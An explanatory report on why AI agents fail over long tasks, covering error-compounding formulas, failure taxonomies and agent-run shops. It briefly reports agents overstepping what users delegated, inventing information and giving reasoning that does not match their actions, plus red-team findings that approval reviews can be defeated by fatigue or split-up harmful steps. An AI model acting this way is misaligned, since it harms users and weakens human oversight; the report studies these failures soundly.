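With a 12-hour horizon, the half-life formula predicts 80% success on tasks of nearly four hours and 99% on tasks of ten minutes. Both predictions are probably too optimistic. Kwa and colleagues found that the task lengths for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, whereas the formula predicts about three times shorter. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while the formula would have given 44 minutes at 80%. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears because both of METR's figures come from one fitted curve. METR (2026) says in a note on the limits of its method that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate.

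Ord has since dropped the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is the half-life formula when k is 1, but when k is below 1, success falls faster at first and more slowly later. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

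At k = 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of 37 seconds or less, instead of the ten minutes found by dividing the horizon by 69. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and in Ord's comparison it gives a 99% length twenty times as long. Ord concludes that lengths for 99% success are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore cannot get a useful figure by dividing a published horizon by 69.

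A value of k below 1 can appear even when the risk inside each task never changes, because some tasks are harder than others. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes safer as a run goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of the shop's jobs are routine, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are tricky, with 5%. Average success over ten steps is 79%. If the shop treated all jobs as alike, it would predict a success rate of 0.79^10, or about 10%, over a hundred steps. The true figure is 46%, because 90% of the routine jobs still succeed and almost none of the tricky ones do.

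METR's tasks vary in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a typical METR curve is compatible with a risk of failure that rises, falls or stays constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task could help to distinguish these possibilities. Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk in METR's repeated runs, and the runs suggested a rising risk for some of the best models. That result assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task, but Zhao's own experiments contradict this assumption.

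The time a person needs for a task is also an uneven measure of an agent's risk of failing it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If every minute carried the same risk, the longer task would carry fifteen times as much. The human timings are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if they were systematically wrong by as much as people's times usually vary, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

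Horizons from software tasks are a poor guide to other work. By the half-life formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon would get 99.5% of five-minute refunds right, but the most accurate agent on Rabanser and colleagues' dashboard scored 80%. Software work inside companies can also differ from the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark for 80% success are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's figures for its internal work.

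### When a longer task makes each step harder

The formula p^n assumes that p stays the same as n grows. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, a and b, and had to calculate

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

for either 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tried 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

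If p^n held, a success rate of 87% over 24 steps would become 76% over 48, but at most 22% of Zhao's 48-step runs were correct throughout. Zhao reports that the share of fully correct runs was 49.5 percentage points below the chance that two runs of a chain would both get the first 24 steps right. That chance cannot be higher than 72%, the rate for a single run.

Most of the drop in performance on the first 24 steps came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task grew to 96 steps, and longer lists explained about half of that drop. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly the level of the short task.

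These were two fairly small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for a refund agent. But a refund agent's prompt also grows with every step, and returning twelve items involves longer lists than returning one. Splitting such a request into smaller jobs could help if something checks each result before the next job starts.

Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. If the refund agent misreads the delivery date at step 5, the wrong date stays in its prompt, and the agent may apply the wrong return policy at step 7. Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied models misled by their own earlier mistakes. Zhao cites this work as one of the experiments that directly examine how errors develop within a task, which can't be determined from success rates for whole tasks. The fresh start in Zhao's experiment removed both the model's earlier reasoning and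 the longer lists, so its results don't separate the two effects.

Errors in stored records persist after the run that made them. If the refund agent marks the wrong order as refunded, it may reject a valid claim in a later run, even if it makes no new mistake. The shop would then count two failures with one cause.

### Success from five minutes to two hours

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments to use tools and realistic tasks. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, split equally into four groups by how long a human was estimated to need. Each model was supposed to try every task three times in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. The table gives success rates in the simpler scaffold for all ten models together and for four of them.

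| Human time | Average of 10 | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-4.5 Air | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 89.9% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 34.3% |

Scores on short tasks were a poor predictor of scores on longer ones. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest of the ten models on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest.

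Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than p^n predicts. They treat a task of 5 to 30 minutes as two short tasks in a row, and one of 30 to 120 minutes as four. For Qwen3 30B, the prediction for the 30–120 minute tasks is 0.758^4, or 33%, and the result was 22%. The same calculation for all ten models gives more mixed results. Six fell below the prediction on the 5–30 minute tasks, one of them barely, but only two did on the 30–120 minute tasks. The multipliers are also rough. Tasks of 30 to 120 minutes probably take much more than four times as long as tasks of under five minutes, and a larger multiplier would lower the prediction and make the models look better by comparison.

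Recovery from mistakes is a likely reason why most models did better on longer tasks than the formula predicts. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. People may recover even better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, whereas a constant risk of failure would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay mistakenly gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Differences in ability between the people could also explain part of the gap.

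At a given error rate, correlation between errors raises the share of flawless runs. Suppose an agent gets 1% of all its steps wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10% of ten-step runs contain at least one. If one run in a hundred goes wrong at all ten steps and the others are perfect, only 1% of runs fail. Khanal and colleagues see success fall faster than p^n and attribute this to correlated errors, since an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But correlation alone can't produce that decline; the error rate itself has to rise with the length of the task.

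Their data contain some evidence of such a rise. The share of runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task grew from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlation, but it also fits Zhao's finding that a longer task can be harder from early on. The scaffold also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which may have contributed to the increase.

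How much scores fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for completed parts, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, against 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The number of steps the agent takes is therefore a better basis for estimating accumulated error than the minutes a person would need.

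In the more elaborate scaffold, the agent could save notes, which then appeared in its prompt at every step to keep earlier facts in view. None of the ten models benefited on the two longer groups of tasks, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues suspect that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space in the prompt.

### What "95% per step" leaves out

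An agent's chance of finishing a long job depends on its accuracy per step and on how many of its errors are repaired. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of completing twenty steps is 36% (0.95^20) if every error is fatal, but 82% (0.99^20) if the agent or a check repairs 80% of the errors. The popular argument that agents cannot do long jobs even at 95% accuracy assumes that every error is fatal.

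The argument also depends on what counts as a step. "Check the return policy" could be one step or three tool calls. If someone divides a ten-step run into twenty smaller steps and keeps the 95% success rate per step, predicted success falls from 60% to 36%, although the agent hasn't changed. The error rate has to be measured on the same steps counted in n. People sometimes use a benchmark score instead, but that is the success rate for a whole task, which already includes many steps.

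Starting from whole runs and working backwards is safer. If the refund agent succeeds in 95% of its ten-step runs, its effective success rate per step is 0.95^(1/10), or 99.5%, including any repairs. If requests with several items take 25 steps, the predicted success rate for them is 0.995^25, or about 88%. If the sandbox result is 75%, the longer requests are probably making individual steps harder, and the shop should try splitting them. If the result is 93%, the agent may be repairing more of its errors, or the extra steps may be easy.

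To find out which, the shop can record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point, such as after step 6, and compare short requests with long ones that begin the same way. Zhao recommends such checkpoints for any test that already repeats its runs, since they add little work. For ordinary ten-step refunds, the shop can skip the formula and count successes. It needs an estimate only for jobs that are too long or too rare to test in large numbers. The further a job's length is from those the shop has tested, the less the shop should rely on the estimate.

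## Classifying the cause of a failed run

Counting successes shows the shop how often its agent fails but not what to repair, because a wrong payment at step 9 may stem from an error at step 3. Someone has to read the traces, name a cause for each failure, and check that another reader would name the same one.

### Finding the first unrecovered error

For *AgentRx* (2026), Barke, Goyal and colleagues at Microsoft Research read 170 failed traces in two passes. First they marked every point where the agent made no progress toward a correct outcome, including errors it later fixed. Then they looked for the critical failure, which is the earliest error in the causal chain that the agent never recovered from. They counted the cause of that error as the cause of the failed run.

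Suppose a customer writes to the shop that one of the lamps in an order arrived broken. The order contains a table lamp for $40 and a floor lamp for $90, and the trace includes these steps:

- Step 3: the agent finds the order, with both lamps.
- Step 5: the delivery lookup times out. The agent tries again and gets the record.
- Step 7: the agent decides to refund the floor lamp.
- Step 8: it works out the amount, $90.
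- Step 9: it pays $90.
- Step 10: it tells the customer and closes the case.

The broken lamp was the table lamp. A reader works backwards from the harm, which is a payment $50 too high in the ledger. At step 9 the agent paid the amount from step 8, which was the correct price for the lamp it had chosen at step 7. But nothing before step 7 indicated the floor lamp, so choosing it was the critical failure. The timeout at step 5 was also an error, but the agent recovered from it.

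A useful way to check the cause of a failure is to imagine correcting a single step. If the agent had picked the table lamp at step 7, the remaining steps would have produced the right refund, but a perfect delivery lookup at step 5 would not have changed the refund.

Long traces make the cause of a failure harder to classify because one error sets off others. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 traces of web and file tasks. In one trace, the agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around the missing file. Much later, a safety filter blocked it. The wrong assumption was the underlying cause, though the block is more conspicuous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar cascade, in which a tool error leads to a reasoning error as the agent tries to recover, and then to an endless loop.

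### Model, scaffold, tool, data or instruction

The critical step shows where the run went wrong, but the right repair depends on what the agent had to work with at that point. The same $90 payment could have any of five origins:

| Fault | What the trace would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both lamps were in the prompt and the agent could have asked, but it guessed | Try another model, or add a check before payment |
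| Scaffold | The scaffold shortened the history and dropped the table lamp | Keep the full order in the prompt |
| Tool | The order lookup returned only the first item | Fix the lookup |
| Data | The order record itself listed only the floor lamp | Correct the record |
| Instruction | The instructions forbade questions to customers before a decision | Change the instructions |

Readers easily blame the model for faults elsewhere in the system because the model writes the words they see. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant system that sent its owner an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A malformed character had made a request fail, and a logging function had written the error messages into the channel meant for data. A later model, asked to find patterns in the data, generated the crisis story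 from the error messages. The most important fix was a single operator that sent log messages elsewhere.

Wu looks for three layers in every incident. The trigger starts the failure (here, the malformed character), the amplifier spreads it (the logging function), and the concealer keeps people from noticing it. In Wu's records, whenever a failure recurred, the earlier repair had addressed only the trigger. A shop can't prevent every odd character in a customer's message, but it can keep error messages from being mistaken for data.

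### Measuring agreement between two readers

Two people should code the same sample of traces without seeing each other's labels. Their raw rate of agreement is too flattering, because two people who usually blame the model will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of traces the two agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

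Suppose two employees classify the causes of 30 failed refunds and agree on 24, or 80%. Each blames the model 60% of the time, a tool 20% and the instructions 20%. They would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%, of the refunds, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.64. With only 30 refunds, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The six disagreements may be more useful than the score, because each can reveal a vague definition.

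Three coders at Microsoft Research agreed with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 traces. But in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that work together, four experts reached only 0.398 on one of the dimensions they coded, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since people who follow the same guidelines can make the same mistake.

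Barke and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to classify each customer-service trace. At that rate, if the refund agent gets 100 requests a week wrong, one person would need about 33 hours to read all the failures. Two people could each classify the same sample of 30 failures in 10 hours, for a combined 20 hours of work.

### Taxonomies from tests

A taxonomy gives coders a fixed list of causes to count. Barke and colleagues derived nine categories from the traces and assigned each critical failure to exactly one. The table shows each category's share for three of their groups of traces.

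| Cause of the critical failure | Retail (39 traces) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and file tasks (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions or plan | 21% | 24% | 18% |
| Invented or altered information | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misread a tool's output | 21% | 33% | 34% |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Request lacked necessary information | 33% | 19% | 0% |
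| No tool existed for the request | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Safety or access rules blocked the agent | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| System failure | 3% | 14% | 2% |

The retail traces come from a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench. Missing information was the most common cause, with 13 of 39 cases, but in a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 49%. Some of the 13 may reflect the vague instructions that Cuadron and colleagues found in τ-bench.

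Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, takes a broader view of agents' behaviour. Roig read 900 sandbox traces by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks with files and databases, and found four recurring patterns, or archetypes:

- premature action, such as guessing how a database is organised instead of looking
- over-helpful invention, where the agent replaces something missing with a plausible substitute
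- distraction by irrelevant information in the prompt
- breakdown under load, with malformed tool calls, loops and erratic recovery

The archetypes are one person's interpretation, and no second coder checked them. They are useful because testers can turn them into tests. For example, the shop could send the agent a request about an order that doesn't exist to see whether it refunds a similar one, or fill the customer's record with old orders to see whether they distract it.

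The best-known taxonomy, MAST, is for systems in which several agents divide the work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks and defined 14 kinds of failure. Problems in the design of the system, such as unclear roles, accounted for about 44% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32%, and poor checking of results for 24%. Agreement between human coders had a kappa of 0.88. An earlier version of the study gave 42%, 37% and 21%, which are still cited.

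MAST suits a shop that has one agent approve refunds and another pay them. It is a poor fit for a single refund agent, which has no other agents to misunderstand. MAST also has no counterpart for four of the nine causes in the table above, including system failures and invalid tool calls.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines the results of 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers that together cover 19 benchmarks. It merges more than sixty named failure categories into six clusters: errors in tool calls, planning failures, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and invalid measurements. This is the widest of the academic taxonomies as a checklist of what to test, but it is less useful for labelling a trace because the clusters are different kinds of thing. For example, "decline over long tasks" describes when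 failures happen, and an invalid measurement is a fault in the test.

Albayaydh and colleagues note that several independent taxonomies divide failures in similar ways, which they consider better evidence than one team's internal consistency. But they built their six clusters from those taxonomies, including MAST, so some resemblance was inevitable. They acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

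### Taxonomies from attacks and live incidents

The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025), lists 27 possible failure modes. Bryan, Severi and colleagues compiled it by interviewing people who build agents, reviewing designs for weaknesses and trying to make existing systems fail. The taxonomy separates security failures, which compromise the system, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those that other AI systems share.

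Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of red teaming, or deliberate attacks by testers, on deployed agents. The attacks confirmed some of the original predictions and refuted others. Testers most consistently exploited human approval, either by wearing reviewers down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that looked harmless. The shop can use the taxonomy before launch to decide what to check, such as whether a customer's message could redirect the agent. Because the taxonomy is based on deliberate attacks, it can't show which failures are most common in ordinary work.

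Two taxonomies from 2026 are based on failures in live use. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping failure modes. A fifth of the incidents were coded twice, and agreement between the codings (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across modes. The modes classify what people could see, stop or undo, so the taxonomy is most useful for deciding which controls an agent needs.

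Many of the 695 incidents involve chatbots, but in 242 the system acted largely on its own. In 91 of those, it went beyond what the user had delegated, and in 54, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. These counts reflect what the press and public reported, and Wang and colleagues don't treat them as failure rates. Their search also missed 23 relevant incidents in a sample of 280 records it had passed over, which suggests that well over 200 are missing in all.

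Wu's taxonomy covers a single live system in far more detail. It sorts 22 incidents over eight weeks into five classes:

| Class | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Skipped operational steps and faulty diagnostic tools | 8 |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 |
| Errors turned into plausible false output | 4 |
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 |

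People reading the system's output noticed about 70% of the failures, while its 4,286 software tests still passed during most of the failures. Most of the faults were in the software and operations around the models. In the benchmark, by contrast, only one of the 39 retail failures was a system failure.

Selection partly explains the contrast. Wu included only silent failures, and the system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, so scripts can break in many places. Wu and an AI assistant also classified the incidents without an independent coder. Even so, a sandbox with dependable mock tools will rarely produce faults like these, so the shop needs categories for them before it goes live.

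### One refund under two taxonomies

Two readers can agree on the facts of the lamp refund and still report different causes if they use different taxonomies. Under Barke and colleagues' taxonomy, the most likely label for step 7 is that the request lacked necessary information, because the customer never said which lamp was broken and the agent could not work it out from the order. Under Roig's taxonomy, the refund is a premature action, because the agent paid it before finding out which lamp was broken.

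Different labels lead to different repairs. A shop that blames the request might add a form that makes customers select the damaged item, while a shop that blames the agent might instruct it to ask for clarification whenever an order contains more than one match. Roig's archetypes all describe the agent's behaviour, so a coder who uses them will never report a badly designed request form as the cause of a failure.

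Coders can also disagree within each taxonomy. The agent introduced a fact that nothing in the trace supported, which fits "invented information" in the table of nine causes. It also filled a gap with a plausible substitute, which fits Roig's over-helpful invention. Neither taxonomy shows which repair works better, but the shop could find out by testing each repair on 50 ambiguous requests in the sandbox and counting the wrong refunds.

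### How far to trust the labels

Overlapping categories are a problem in every taxonomy here. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three failures and finds that one of them does not fit any single entry. Some lists also mix causes with symptoms. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes the category "step loop", but a loop may be a symptom of a tool repeatedly returning an empty result. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) separates fault types, symptoms and root causes.

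*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure, on the grounds that failures often have several interacting causes. Barke and colleagues require a single label. The shop can do both by counting one primary cause per run, so that the shares for each cause add up to 100%, and listing the other errors beside it.

A more serious objection is that failures on benchmarks may not resemble those in live work. The share of failures due to each cause certainly doesn't carry over from one kind of task to another. In the table of nine causes, missing information explains a third of the retail failures and none of those on web and file tasks. The categories seem to apply more widely. Barke and colleagues fixed their list before coding a further 45 traces from other systems, and all 23 incidents that Wang and colleagues' search had missed fitted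 that team's existing failure modes. This is only moderate evidence, because people who designed a set of categories will usually find one that fits. The shop can use the categories, but it has to count its own failures to find out how common each cause is.

AI judges could cheaply count failures by cause, but they often mislabel traces. On its own, a judge running on GPT-5 found the exact critical step in 30% of the retail traces and the right category in 31%. Barke and colleagues then had a model derive rules from the tools and the shop's policy, checked every step against those rules, and gave the judge a list of violations. Its best scores rose to 43% for the step and 47% for the category. A judge using a checklist of the nine categories never correctly labeled a case of missing information, the most common cause in the sample, with or without the list of violations.

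Small changes in wording can also make a judge unreliable. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a judge's kappa for identifying timed-out runs was 0.48 with the original definition and 0 with a more elaborate instruction. Including examples can help. Cemri and colleagues' AI annotator reached a kappa of 0.77 with examples and 0.58 without them.

AI judges seem particularly weak at tracing an early mistake to its consequences. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), which examines models' reasoning instead of agents' traces, had two AI judges label 600 outputs. They agreed on 71% of the outputs, but never on the category for an early error that silently carries through to the answer. Two people using the same taxonomy had reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.906.

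The best argument for using a judge anyway is its low cost. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost about $0.18 per trace, so the shop could classify a week's 100 failures for $18 instead of spending 33 hours reading them. Newer models may also be better judges than GPT-5. A sensible approach is to have the judge sort all the failures and have people read every expensive one and a random sample of the rest. The sample shows how often the judge is wrong in each category, which matters because overall accuracy could be high even if the judge always missed one category.

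The agent's stated reasoning can mislead human readers as well as judges. At step 7 the agent might write that floor lamps break more often in the post, even though something else determined its choice. In MAST, mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions account for 13.2% of failures. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by coding only observable evidence, not inferred intentions.

The shop can also test an explanation. If it swaps the order of the two lamps in the record and reruns step 7 twenty times, and the agent now usually refunds the table lamp, then the agent was picking by position in the list, whatever reason it gave. The rerun needs the records as they stood when the agent first ran step 7, so the shop has to save them with the trace.

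## Recognising planning errors in live operation

A trace shows why one run failed, but an agent that manages a business for weeks can make mistakes that aren't visible in any single run. For example, an order for napkins looks harmless in its own trace, but it is a mistake if the agent already placed the same order on Monday. Only someone who compares the records of both days will notice.

Planning errors of this kind have at least four mechanisms:

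- lost memory: the agent no longer has, or doesn't look up, something it once knew
- poor timing: it does the right thing too early, too late or not at all
- no revision after failure: it keeps trying an approach that has already failed
- wrong subgoal: it works towards an intermediate aim that doesn't serve the main one

Suppose the refund agent promises a customer an answer by Friday and never sends it. The promise may have dropped out of its prompt, or it may still be there but nothing in the scaffold starts a run on Friday. The agent may have tried a broken mail tool forty times, or put off old cases to close more new ones. A stored list would preserve the promise, a timer would start the run on Friday, and a retry limit would stop the repeated attempts. None of these would help if the agent was pursuing the wrong goal by putting new cases ahead of old ones.

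Two companies published detailed evidence of planning errors in 2026. Andon Labs put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco, and Bottleneck Labs, a start-up, ran two shorter trials. Neither company is a neutral observer, because each reported on its own work, and in September Andon Labs began offering other businesses the platform its agents run on.

### The Stockholm café

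Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Human baristas made the coffee, and an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, managed almost everything else, according to the Associated Press article *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026).

The preparations went well. PYMNTS reports that the agent analysed the lease and made a prioritised list of tasks, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that the agent set up electricity, internet and wholesale accounts and secured a permit for outdoor seating. Most of these tasks come up once and have a clear end, unlike keeping a café supplied with bread every day.

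On some days the agent ordered too much bread. On others it ordered too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The late orders are plainly errors of timing, but the surplus is harder to judge, because a good manager also has bread left over on most days. Suppose a missing sandwich costs the café $6 in lost profit and an unsold one costs $2 in ingredients. The best order is then large enough to meet demand on

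6 / (6 + 2) = 75%

of days. (Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem.) With these invented costs, a café that never had leftovers would be ordering too little. Surplus bread is evidence of a planning error only if there is more of it than the costs justify.

The agent also bought four first-aid kits, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When old orders drop out of the window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

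Lost memory could explain why an agent buys gloves when it already has plenty, but it fits some of the other orders less well. PYMNTS reports ten orders to one supplier within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. An agent could remember all ten and still time them poorly, ordering each item as the need came up when a single combined order would have saved most of the fees.

The order for 6,000 napkins may not have been a mistake. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reports that the cafe had 50 to 80 visitors a day early on. If each visitor used two napkins, the order would last between five and nine weeks. The visitor count is an estimate from a coffee trade site, but the calculation illustrates why a large order should be compared with expected use before anyone calls it a mistake.

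The café's order of canned tomatoes, one of its best-known purchases, seems to have had a different cause from the glove order. Landymore groups it with the orders that Petersson blamed on memory. But according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly. The agent remembered the problem but looked for tomatoes that would keep instead of tomatoes that would work in a sandwich, so a larger context window would not have prevented the mistake.

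The agent also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The agent may have forgotten about the missing stove or never taken it into account, but in either case it changed only the cooking method when it should have reconsidered its plan to cook the eggs.

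By the time of the Associated Press report in May, the café had taken in more than $5,700, and less than $5,000 of its budget remained. Landymore blames the spending on needless supplies, which is hard to believe. At ten cents each, 3,000 gloves would cost $300, or about 2% of the $16,000 spent. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* attributes the $16,000 to start-up costs. If the budget had to cover the $13,000 deposit, the deposit alone would account for most of the spending.

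The café's later results were a more serious problem than the spent budget. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the agent's token costs, the fees for running the model, matched or exceeded the café's revenue. With so few sales, the café would not be profitable even if the agent ordered bread and gloves perfectly.

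### Andon Market

Andon Labs' San Francisco store opened on April 10, 2026. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the agent found contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed candidates.

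SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the AI agent running the boutique got it ready for opening day but did not schedule anyone to work. Later that spring, further scheduling errors closed the store for three days. The agent had hired the staff and set the opening hours itself, so it had the facts it needed. On the public evidence, this was an error of timing, because the agent failed to act on those facts by a fixed date. A simple program could have caught the error by listing any opening hours with no employee assigned.

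In the clearest case of lost memory, the agent ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It had evidently retained the fact that the store had the covers but lost the reason for buying them. A stock list would have helped only if it also recorded the purpose of each purchase.

Visitors noticed many candles, along with a few board games, some honey and an odd assortment of books. It is unclear why the agent ordered so many candles. It may have lost track of earlier orders, ignored poor sales or decided that candles suited a tasteful boutique. The traces could distinguish these possibilities. If the agent looked up the stock and sales figures before ordering more, it had the relevant facts and the fault lies in its judgement.

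In August the store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

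The attendance policy was in storage the whole time, but nothing prompted the agent to look at it, so more storage would not have helped. In the experiments by Khanal and colleagues, agents that saved notes for themselves did no better on long tasks. The attendance case suggests one reason why a stored note can be useless, which is that the agent may not check it when it matters. A scaffold that showed the agent the policy whenever someone clocked in late would address the fault directly.

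The agent kept issuing warnings after they had failed, which also suggests that it wasn't revising its plan. A patient manager might do the same on purpose, though. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, but earlier dismissal isn't always better. The agent's failure to apply a rule it had set is stronger evidence of an error.

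Some recurring errors are small. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an account in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum of how the agent, when viewing photos of the floor, repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. Misidentifying the cover is a perception error, but repeating the request is a planning error because the agent either doesn't retain the outcome or doesn't change course.

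The same clerk sometimes ignores the agent's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Employees who quietly correct a bad plan protect the business, but anyone who judges the agent by results alone will then overrate its decisions.

The store lost $13,000 in its first weeks. The agent had said it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In August, after four months, the store had made sales but no profit. By September about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot.

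### Bottleneck Labs' trials

In the first trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, one agent had 24 hours, a computer, an email address and $350 to grow an existing iPhone app. The agent brought in no new revenue, and the number of users went from 61 to 66.

The agent made some sensible changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, and login errors delayed its attempts to buy advertisements from Apple and Meta. It found one legitimate route when the founder of a patients' support group agreed to post about the app on its behalf.

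In the final 12 hours the agent changed the price six times and ended by making the app free. It changed the price far too often to learn whether any price worked. The changes were also aimed at the wrong problem. A lower price can persuade people who have seen the app, but throughout the day, hardly anyone saw it.

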